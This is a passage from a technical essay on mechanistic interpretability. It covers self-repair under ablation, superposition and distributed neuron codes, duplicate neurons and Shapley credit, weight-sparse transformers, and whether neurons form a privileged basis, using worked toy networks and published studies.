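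Self-repair occurred in many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of the repair came from normalisation alone. If S and S′ are the scales by which the model divides the stream before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

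$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so normalisation magnifies everything that remains. If a token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.21, because the 2% magnification restores 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

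Individual neurons compensated for some of the remaining effect of removing an attention head. Suppose a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7x, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. For one head in Llama-7B, the most compensating neuron in the final layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For a head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

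Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it has one, and that nothing is being repaired. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had one such neuron, in layer 18. Replacing its activation with the one from the opposite statement cut the model's combined preference for the right answers from 7.78 to 3.67. But Huang and colleagues had found that swapping one neuron's activation did little, so the share that a single neuron carries evidently varies a great deal.

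Ahmad and colleagues then varied the swap by degrees. They write λ = 1 for the neuron's normal activation, 0 for the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 for a full swap. Between those limits, the support that a later unit r gave to the right answer was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If γ_r is negative, the unit opposes the main neuron's signal when the network runs normally, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. An investigator who compares only the intact and ablated networks sees the unit's contribution rise and may conclude that it has started compensating for the ablation. Of 81 later units, some of them neurons, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

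This account doesn't require components that detect damage, and it fits the example of x and −0.7x. It doesn't show that a unit's slope is the same in every context. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position in the text, with closely matched prompts, conditions under which context varies least. Rushing and Nanda found their changing set of neurons in ordinary text. The line also levels off beyond a full swap. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than in the earlier study, but removing a head often shrinks the stream, while swapping one answer's signal for another's may not.

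Other evidence suggests that opposition between components is part of normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers wrote to the stream on about 100,000 tokens, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling the first layer's contribution made the second layer oppose it more. When the researchers removed that contribution, the second layer could write in the missing direction instead, most strongly in early layers.

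The second layer reversed some of the strongest directions in the first layer's output almost completely and reinforced others. A neuron's vector may therefore survive for many layers or for only one, depending on its direction and on the text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidates, such as "hundred", "thousand" and "million" for part of a long number, and that the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. They measured whole layers, while *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces cancellation between adjacent layers in gated models to particular neurons.

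Compensation also has limits. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables of data and finds that one typically did not recover from interventions on its early layers. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter language model made it collapse completely.

### Why a small ablation effect is weak evidence

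McGrath and colleagues give two toy models that show what an ablation cannot distinguish. In both, a component x normally equals the input u, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In two example models, a neuron's value x normally equals u, and the output is x + f, where f comes from a later component. In the first model, f = −x, so the later component cancels x and the output is always 0. In the second, f is 0 when x equals u and u otherwise, so the output is u both in normal runs and when x is set to 0. Setting x to 0 therefore changes the output in neither model, even though x supplies the entire output in every normal run of the second model and contributes nothing in the first.

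A component can therefore work constantly and still have only a small effect. Putting out a fire in a room with a thermostat may barely change the temperature, because the boiler then produces more heat, even though the fire had been heating the room. A small effect can also mean that the tests never included the right context, as with c = 0, or that another neuron permanently does the same job, which the next section discusses.

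Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" is of a component with a large direct effect that later components fully make up for. What the component contributes while the network is intact differs from what the network would lose without it, and neither is the truer effect. Cummins's account of function suggests looking at the contribution, but the direct effect doesn't measure that reliably. In the example of x and −0.7x, most of what the head writes never reaches the final score.

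Ablations still provide some information. Rushing and Nanda note that finding a circuit, the set of components behind a behaviour, only requires deciding which components matter. A few matter far more than the rest, so the same ones will often still rank highest despite partial compensation. Large effects need interpretation too. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, masking the critical neurons ruined performance on all seven benchmarks tested. This shows that the models needed those neurons but not what the neurons did, much as cutting a computer's power cable reveals little about the cable's role in any particular program.

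### Three ways to state a function despite context

One option is to claim something about every context. For h1 in the example with z, a true claim of this kind is

$$\text{for all } c \in [0,1]:\quad 0 \le E(0 \to 1) \le 1$$

The proof is short because ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. The claim holds however often each value of c occurs, so we don't need a dataset to prove it. However, it allows for h1 having no effect. For a neuron that feeds into a later gated neuron, the range usually includes both positive and negative effects. With w_in·w_out = 1, the effect per unit of activation is never below about −0.28, the lowest value of Swish, but it has no upper limit unless we can bound the gate. A later section covers proofs that bound such interactions.

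An average over a distribution D is easier to obtain and usually gives a definite number:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[E_x(0 \to 1)]$$

If c = 1 on 30% of inputs, h1's average effect is 0.3. Most published results about self-repair are averages of this kind. The average depends on D, as a measured ablation effect does. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In the gated example, the effect is +1.76 in one context and −0.27 in the other. If the first context occurs about 13% of the time, the average is roughly zero, even though the neuron affects the output on every input.

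We can instead name the context and make an exact claim within it:

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad C(x) \implies E_x(0 \to 1) = 1$$

For h1, C is "c = 1". The resulting claim is the most informative one about h1, and it remains true if c = 1 becomes rare. But it doesn't cover what happens when C is false, and somebody has to find C. The condition can refer to the text ("the sentence is in English") or to the network's state ("the gate value is positive"). Conditions on the text are easier to understand but harder to check exactly, and connecting them to conditions on the state requires a further proof about the earlier layers. For Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment neurons, the sign of the gate value is a convenient condition on the state, but a claim based on it covers only what the neuron writes, which later layers may cancel.

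### When the list of conditions becomes too long

Someone who thinks neurons have functions can reply that a conditional function is still a function. For example, a brake's function is to slow a car, even though it can do this only when the car is moving. This reply seems right for h1, because "raises z by 1 when c is 1" is a short, exact description that can be proved.

Some neurons may have no useful conditional function. We could always list a neuron's effect in every possible context, but the list may be enormous. In the formula with one later layer of ReLU neurons, each later neuron may be on or off, so twenty of them have up to about a million on-off patterns, each of which can give our neuron a different effect. A single layer of Llama-7B contains 11,008 neurons.

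A description's length is better measured by the shortest accurate rule than by the number of contexts. For example, "The effect is 1 if at least five of these twenty neurons are active" covers all million patterns in one line. Ahmad and colleagues' straight line similarly replaces many separate interventions with one variable and a slope. It also matters whether someone can check the rule's condition without running the rest of the network. If the only accurate rule is to recompute every later layer, the description repeats the network's own arithmetic and fails Cummins's requirement that an explanation use something simpler than what it explains.

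No exact length separates a useful rule from a useless one. An investigator can shorten a rule by allowing exceptions, for example by giving two or three conditions under which the effect is positive and the share of inputs for which this fails. The shorter rule again depends on the distribution of inputs, but it shows exceptions that an average would hide.

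## When several neurons carry one function

A neuron may share its function with other neurons, so a description of that function can be true of the group but false of every neuron in it.

### From distributed codes to superposition

The simplest way for a network to store a concept is to dedicate one neuron to it. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described an alternative called distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many neurons represents each concept and each neuron takes part in many patterns. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites Paul Smolensky's work from the same year for the point that the high-level concepts a network computes with need not line up with individual neurons.

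Distributed codes can represent many concepts with few neurons. Ten neurons that each represent one concept can represent only ten, while ten neurons that are each on or off can form 1,023 patterns with at least one neuron on. However, two patterns present at once may combine into what looks like a third.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this old idea into a more specific hypothesis about trained networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. Under this hypothesis, the network represents each feature by a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations, and adds up the patterns of the features present. If there are more features than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of others. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition and the unwanted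 signal interference. Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

Overlap is affordable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Suppose there are n features, each present independently with probability p. The average loss then splits according to how many are present at once:

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1} L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2} L_2 + \dots$$

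Here L_k adds up the loss over all the ways of choosing k features. When p is small enough, the terms from L_2 onwards contribute little to the loss, so the network mainly has to handle inputs with one feature correctly. On those inputs, a later ReLU neuron can set negative interference to zero, and a negative constant b lets it do the same to small positive interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features f1 and f2 are stored in a single number h = f1 − f2. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) recovers f1 and ReLU(−h) recovers f2, except when both features are present and cancel. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a code that stores f1 and always guesses that f2 is absent. Storing both features in h therefore makes the error fifty times smaller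 at p = 0.01, but larger when p is above 0.5. Without the ReLU, a linear function of h can explain only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned such codes by themselves. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

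A polysemantic neuron is also weaker evidence of superposition than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that if we store one feature on each of two neurons and then rotate the code by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The features' directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

### Three features on two neurons

To see how an overlapping code affects specifications, suppose two neurons have activations a1 and a2. Feature 1 adds (1,0) to (a1, a2), feature 2 adds (1,1), and feature 3 adds (0,1).

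| Features present | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |

Let X be the inputs on which features 1 and 3 do not occur together. The first six rows prove this specification for the pair:

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad \begin{aligned} \text{feature 1 is present} &\iff a_1 > a_2 \\ \text{feature 2 is present} &\iff a_1 + a_2 > 1 \\ \text{feature 3 is present} &\iff a_2 > a_1 \end{aligned}$$

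A later layer can apply each of the three tests with one ReLU neuron. For example, ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1) is positive exactly when the test for feature 2 succeeds.

None of the three lines can be rewritten to mention only one neuron. The activation a1 is 1 for feature 1 alone and for feature 2 alone, so no threshold or other rule that uses only a1 can distinguish them. The activation a2 separates those two, but it is 1 for feature 2 alone and for feature 3 alone, and 0 for feature 1 alone and for an empty input.

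The specification fails when features 1 and 3 occur together. Without feature 2, they produce (1,1), the same activations as feature 2 alone, so no later component can use these activations to tell the two cases apart. If the features are independent, 1 and 3 coincide with probability p², which is 9% of inputs at p = 0.3 and one in 10,000 at p = 0.01. At the lower rate, a test on 1,000 random inputs would find no error about 90% of the time. Sparsity lets the network use this code with few errors, but the specification still doesn't hold for all inputs.

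Neuron 1 still has an exact description of its own. It is positive exactly when feature 1 or feature 2 is present. This holds in all eight rows, a wider range than the pair's specification covers. If feature 1 were French text and feature 2 a mention of tax law, the neuron would activate for "French or tax law". The description doesn't cover what the activation is for, because later neurons use it together with a2. If we set a1 to zero, the network fails to detect feature 1 when it occurs alone and misidentifies feature 2 as feature 3. Explaining the second error requires knowing about neuron 2.

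### What sparse probes found

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for both arrangements in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes to look for over 100 features. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 finds the best single neuron, and raising k shows whether a combination does better. For small k, one of their methods can prove that no other k neurons from a preselected pool would fit the data better. The proof concerns the classifier and its dataset, and the network might not use those neurons in the same way.

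In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found combinations of neurons that detect pairs of words with a different meaning together, such as "social security". Many single neurons seemed to detect one of the 21 compounds almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text they also activated for a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. For "social security", the summed activations of three such neurons in one layer separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. All three neurons responded to "social security", but each also responded to a different assortment of other things.

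Word pairs suit this kind of code because only one pair of tokens can end at any position in a text. Two features therefore can't occur together, which rules out the collision between features 1 and 3 in the two-neuron code. A proof about such a group could use a much better set X than one based on rarity, because the structure of text guarantees that the features never overlap.

Single neurons were good at detecting broader properties of a passage, mainly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, for code in the programming language Go, and for US patent documents. The Go neuron activated on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has over forty times as many neurons. The larger model presumably spreads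 the function over more neurons, though ablating one neuron isn't enough to tell whether this is the cause or later layers are compensating for the missing neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues thought these neurons were dedicated to one feature, but stressed that this is hard to prove because it is difficult to define the concept and rule out rare exceptions. The French neuron, for example, also activated on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not activate inside comments.

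A probe that needs several neurons doesn't always indicate superposition. Suppose one neuron responds to living people, another to women and a third to soccer players. A probe for living female soccer players would do poorly with one neuron and well with three, yet each neuron would have a clear function. The group's function follows from those three functions, so a proof could treat the neurons one at a time, which it could not do for the two-neuron code.

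Because the method seeks the smallest set of neurons that predicts a feature, it may leave out neurons that duplicate the ones it has already chosen.

### Two neurons with the same job

Let h and h′ be two neurons that are both 1 on some inputs and both 0 on the rest, and let the network's output be

$$y = \min(1,\ h + h') = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - h - h')$$

When both neurons are active, y is 1. Removing either one leaves y at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. In this network, h′ operates on every input, whereas the compensation in the previous section's thermostat example starts only after an ablation.

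Single ablation suggests that neither neuron does anything, which can't be right, because together they produce the entire output. Joint ablation gives the correct total but doesn't divide it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a coalition, does divide it. We build up the network by adding its neurons one at a time and average what each neuron adds over every possible order. With two neurons there are two orders:

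$$\phi_h = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[y(h \text{ alone}) - y(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[y(\text{both}) - y(h' \text{ alone})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The other neuron also gets ½, so the shares add up to the output. The previous section's example, z = ReLU(h1 + c − 1), needed this kind of rule because removing either h1 or c removed the whole output. The table compares the two networks when both parts are active.

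| Measure | Either is enough: min(1, h + h′) | Both are needed: ReLU(h1 + c − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of output when one is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of output when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one present | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value divides the credit fairly, but it gives the same answer for two neurons that can each do the job alone as for two that are both needed. An engineer would care most about that difference. The value also depends on how many neurons share the job, so each of ten duplicates would get 0.1. Computing it exactly for twenty neurons would mean evaluating about a million combinations.

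None of the three numbers is the function of h. An exact statement about h alone does exist, though:

$$\text{for all } h' \in \{0, 1\}:\quad h = 1 \implies y = 1$$

So an active h is enough to make the output y equal 1, whatever its twin h′ does. On ordinary inputs, y is also 0 whenever h is 0, because the twins agree. This no longer holds if someone switches off h and leaves h′ running. The claim "the output is 1 exactly when h is active" is therefore true if the specification covers only ordinary runs, but false if it also covers interventions.

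The zero in the table is also fragile. With both neurons at 1, their sum is 2, well above the point where the output stops rising, so a small change in either has no effect on the loss. Developers often penalize large weights during training, which would shrink both contributions until they sum to about 1. At ½ each, removing either neuron would halve the output, even though the full network would compute the same output as before on every input and each neuron's Shapley value would still be ½.

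### Networks trained to use few connections

If ordinary training spreads a function over many neurons, one response is to train differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and zeroed most of the weights in each matrix after every training step, keeping only the largest. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

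They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else mean-ablated. A circuit's nodes include neurons, channels inside attention heads, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

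The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Each neuron can be described briefly on its own, but only the whole circuit closes the string with the matching mark.

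A circuit that counts nested brackets has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model failed this way, as did ordinary models of similar capability. I find this successful prediction more convincing than the circuit's small size, because it concerned inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

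In the same circuit, two successive attention layers write closely matching values to the channel that holds the nesting depth. Gao and colleagues removed the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first to compensate. To test whether this was justified, they replaced the second layer's value in the full model with a linear function of the first layer's. This raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the value to zero, so the second layer mostly, but not entirely, repeated the first. Gao and colleagues warn that merging nodes this way can hide superposition when the nodes are not truly redundant.

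On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on its training text. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. They don't expect such models to match frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two. They could shift a dense model's choice of quotation mark by editing one channel of the sparse model paired with it, but they call these results preliminary.

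Even in sparse models, concepts in the more complex tasks remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not the case in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so choosing a unit smaller than the neuron doesn't guarantee a single function either.

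### What fixes the boundary of a group

Before proving something about a group of neurons, someone has to decide which neurons belong to it. In the work by Gao and colleagues, the target loss and the kind of ablation largely settle this for a given task. The target loss is 0.15, and a stricter target needs a larger circuit. For the ablation, they also tried swapping activations between paired prompts, which gave good scores more easily but left out parts of the mechanism. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations therefore never disturbs the part of the mechanism that copies the name, so that part seems not to belong to the circuit.

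*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses two tests that together constrain the boundary better than either does alone. Let m(K) be the model's performance when we mean-ablate every neuron outside K. With N for all the neurons and C for the group,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

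A perfect group scores 1 for faithfulness, because it performs the whole function alone, and 0 for completeness, because nothing outside it can perform any part of that function.

We can apply these tests to the duplicate neurons, h and h′, using zero ablation and an input that activates both. The group containing only h has a faithfulness of 1, so a search for the smallest sufficient group would stop at either h or h′. The completeness of h alone is also 1, the worst possible score, because h′ still performs the whole function when h is removed. Only the pair has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Gao and colleagues ran a check of this kind by removing each circuit from the full model, and performance collapsed.

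More than one group of neurons can pass both tests. If three neurons are active and the output is 1 when at least two of them are, any two can produce the output without the third. If we remove those two, the third can't produce it alone. So all three pairs score a perfect 1 and 0, and so does the full trio. Since the neurons are interchangeable, there is no reason to choose one pair over another.

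Groups also overlap. In the two-neuron code, neuron 1 is used to read all three features. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but closing strings uses only 9 of them. The success of random neurons in the test by Huang and colleagues also suggests that a group found by a classifier may reflect the classifier more than the network.

Enlarging the group to include the whole network would avoid these problems, because the whole network has a definite function. But that function explains nothing in Cummins's sense, since the part is then no simpler than the whole. A larger group also has more internal states for a proof to cover, though it needs fewer conditions on its surroundings.

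I think the choice of unit should depend on the claim being proved. "Feature 2 is present exactly when a1 + a2 exceeds 1" requires both neurons, while "Neuron 1 is positive exactly when feature 1 or 2 is present" and "h is enough to make the output 1" each require only one. A proof about a named group remains valid even if another group would have worked as well, so the lack of a unique boundary casts doubt only on the further claim that this is the group responsible for the behaviour.

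## Whether neurons are the right coordinates

All the groups in the previous section were made of neurons, but we can describe a layer's activations in other ways. Some researchers argue that neurons are an arbitrary choice of unit and that other directions in activation space have clearer functions.

### What a basis is

A layer with two neurons outputs a pair of numbers, which we can picture as a point on graph paper. A basis is a set of directions, such as "right" and "up", from which we can build every point as a weighted sum in exactly one way. The weights are the point's coordinates. The neuron basis has one direction per neuron, and the coordinates are the activations.

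Other bases describe the same points. In the XOR network from earlier sections, we could record the sum s = h1 + h2 and the difference d = h2 − h1. On the input (1,1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 2, so s is 3 and d is 1. This loses no information, and the output h2 − 2·h1 becomes (3d − s)/2.

If the layer is purely linear, nothing favours one description over the other. Let the layer compute h = Wx and let the next weights compute y = Vh. For any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix M⁻¹ undoes,

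$$y = V W x = (V M^{-1})(M W)\,x$$

The right-hand side is a network with different weights. Its hidden layer computes Mh instead of h, but the network gives the same output as the original for every x. By choosing M, we can turn any nonzero weighted sum of the old coordinates into a single new coordinate. A claim about one coordinate of such a layer is therefore about an arbitrary choice of how to write the network down.

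Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis. Their example is word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. Researchers look for meaningful directions among these vectors, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", rather than asking what the seventh entry of an embedding means.

### Why a nonlinearity singles out neurons

Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, it removes most of this freedom. Let z1 and z2 be two neurons' totals before ReLU, and compare two cases.

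| Totals (z1, z2) | Original neurons: ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2) | New neurons: ReLU(z1 + z2), ReLU(z2 − z1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The original neurons distinguish the two cases and the new ones do not, so no later weights can undo the change.

In general, later weights can undo a change M only if

$$\text{ReLU}(Mz) = M\,\text{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

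Suppose one new neuron mixes two old ones, with total p·z1 + q·z2. If p and q are both positive, at z1 = 1 and z2 = −p/q the left side is 0 but the right side is p. If q is negative, at z1 = 0 and z2 = −1 the left side is −q, which is positive, but the right side is 0. The same argument rules out a negative p. Each new neuron must therefore be a positive multiple of one old neuron.

A basis that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues typically use the word "neuron" only for its directions. We can still describe the activations after ReLU in rotated coordinates, as we did with s and d. But s and d are then summaries of what the neurons computed, and no ReLU acts on them.

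In a transformer, the hidden layer that contains the neurons has a privileged basis, but the residual stream mostly does not, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices. The BERT "neurons" in an earlier section were coordinates of a residual-stream state, which may help explain why they did no better than random directions.

### Changes that leave the network's output the same

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. Reordering the neurons in a layer is one, provided that each neuron keeps its own input and output weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also gives the general form of the doubling example in the first section, which rescales a ReLU neuron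 by any α > 0:

$$(w_{\text{in}},\ b,\ w_{\text{out}}) \mapsto (\alpha w_{\text{in}},\ \alpha b,\ w_{\text{out}}/\alpha)$$

A gated neuron's activation is proportional to w_in, so we can multiply w_in by any nonzero number c and divide w_out by c without changing what the neuron adds to the layer's output. Choosing c = −1 gives the sign flip from the first section. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because doubling Swish's input from 2 to 4 more than doubles its output, from about 1.76 to about 3.93.

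Knowing a ReLU network's output for every input determines its weights only up to reordering and rescaling, according to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021). Sometimes even that is impossible, because some settings of the weights may have further symmetries, though a set of settings with positive measure has none, according to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023).

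The duplicate neurons from the previous section have an extra symmetry of this kind. Because h and h′ always agree in ordinary runs, min(1, h + h′) and min(1, 2h) give the same output on every input, but removing h changes only the second.

To see which claims survive rescaling, take h1 in the XOR network and multiply its input weights and constant by 3. Its activation becomes ReLU(3x1 + 3x2 − 3), which is 3·h1. To keep the output the same, its output weight must change from −2 to −2/3:

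$$h_2 - 2h_1 = h_2 - \tfrac{2}{3}(3h_1)$$

| Property of the neuron | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Positive exactly when both inputs are 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Activation on (1,1) | 1 | 3 |
| More active than h2 on (1,1) | No | Yes |
| Contribution to the output on (1,1) | −2 | −2 |
| Output on (1,1) with the neuron set to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Output on (1,1) with the neuron set to its mean | 1.5 | 1.5 |
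| Output on (1,1) with the neuron set to 1 | 0 | 4/3 |

Rescaling a neuron doesn't change a·w_out (as noted in the first section), the ratio between its activations on two inputs, or the angles between its weight vectors. Zero, mean and resample ablation also have the same effect after rescaling, because their replacement values rescale with the neuron. Rescaling does change the effect of setting the activation to a fixed number, such as 1, or of applying a fixed threshold. Comparing the raw activations of two neurons is meaningless unless we fix their scales first.

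We can remove the ambiguity of scale by requiring every w_out to have length 1. The activation then measures the size of the neuron's contribution. For h1, the activation on (1,1) becomes 2 and the output weight becomes −1. Gated neurons also need a rule for choosing the sign.

### Neurons compared with random directions

A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee alignment. An early experiment suggested that features don't align with neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the held-out images that most activated single units in a network trained on handwritten digits. They did the same for random directions v, choosing the images whose activations in that layer had the largest dot product with v.

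Both sets had recognisable themes. The top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The same happened with AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that most of the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, not in the individual units.

They judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the highest values along each direction. People often find a pattern in such images, so this test could easily miss a difference between neurons and random directions.

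*Network Dissection* made the comparison with labelled concepts, applying a random rotation to the activations of the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If meaningful directions were everywhere, a rotation would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also reports a significant drop in a second network.

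The rotation removed no information, because a later layer could undo it first and continue as before. A network can thus classify equally well whether or not its coordinates match human concepts. The result also doesn't show that the network uses its detectors for the concepts they match, an objection that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises.

If the activation function causes the alignment, removing it should remove the advantage of neurons. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* reports a test of this. In an ordinary ResNet-50, interpretability fell as the coordinates rotated away from the neurons. In a modified version with no activation function at the layer under study, interpretability did not fall, and in one layer it rose. However, the modified networks had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, which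 weakens the comparison.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a more direct intervention, which used new activation functions that privilege directions other than the usual neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity determines where activations cluster, though a cluster may not correspond to a concept that people recognise.

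The neuron basis is still not the only one a network could use. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the basis matters but that networks don't need one unique basis to reach the same accuracy. Rotation experiments are consistent with this because they compare neurons only with random directions, not with every alternative.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the original coordinates of hidden states in 12 language models with randomly rotated ones. The theory gives little reason to expect the original coordinates to be special. For each coordinate in one model, they used one set of sentences to find the best-correlated coordinate in another model, then measured the correlation on different sentences. The average correlation across pairs of models was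 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original coordinates had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs.

The original coordinates also matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences more closely than rotated coordinates did, with average correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. But a rotation trained to maximise the match did better than the original coordinates in essentially every comparison. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the coordinates partially canonical. They mention two possible reasons for a preference for particular coordinates in the residual stream. Some operations in a transformer act on each coordinate separately, and so do common training procedures such as the Adam optimiser.

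They also point out that a polysemantic unit can still be special, because it may respond to several things and yet be more selective for one of them than a random mixture of units would be.

### Learned features as units

No basis can give every feature its own coordinate if there are more features than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by using more directions than the space has dimensions. Given an activation vector x, it computes

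$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalising the number or size of the active entries in f. Each entry, or latent, has a direction in W_dec, and researchers hope each latent stands for one concept. A transcoder is similar but learns to reproduce the computation of a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing x.

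The case for these methods is easiest to see in the two-neuron code from the previous section, where features 1, 2 and 3 add (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1). Three latents can apply the tests given there:

$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2), \quad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1), \quad f_3 = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1)$$

When a single feature is present, only its own latent is active, and the reconstruction is exact.

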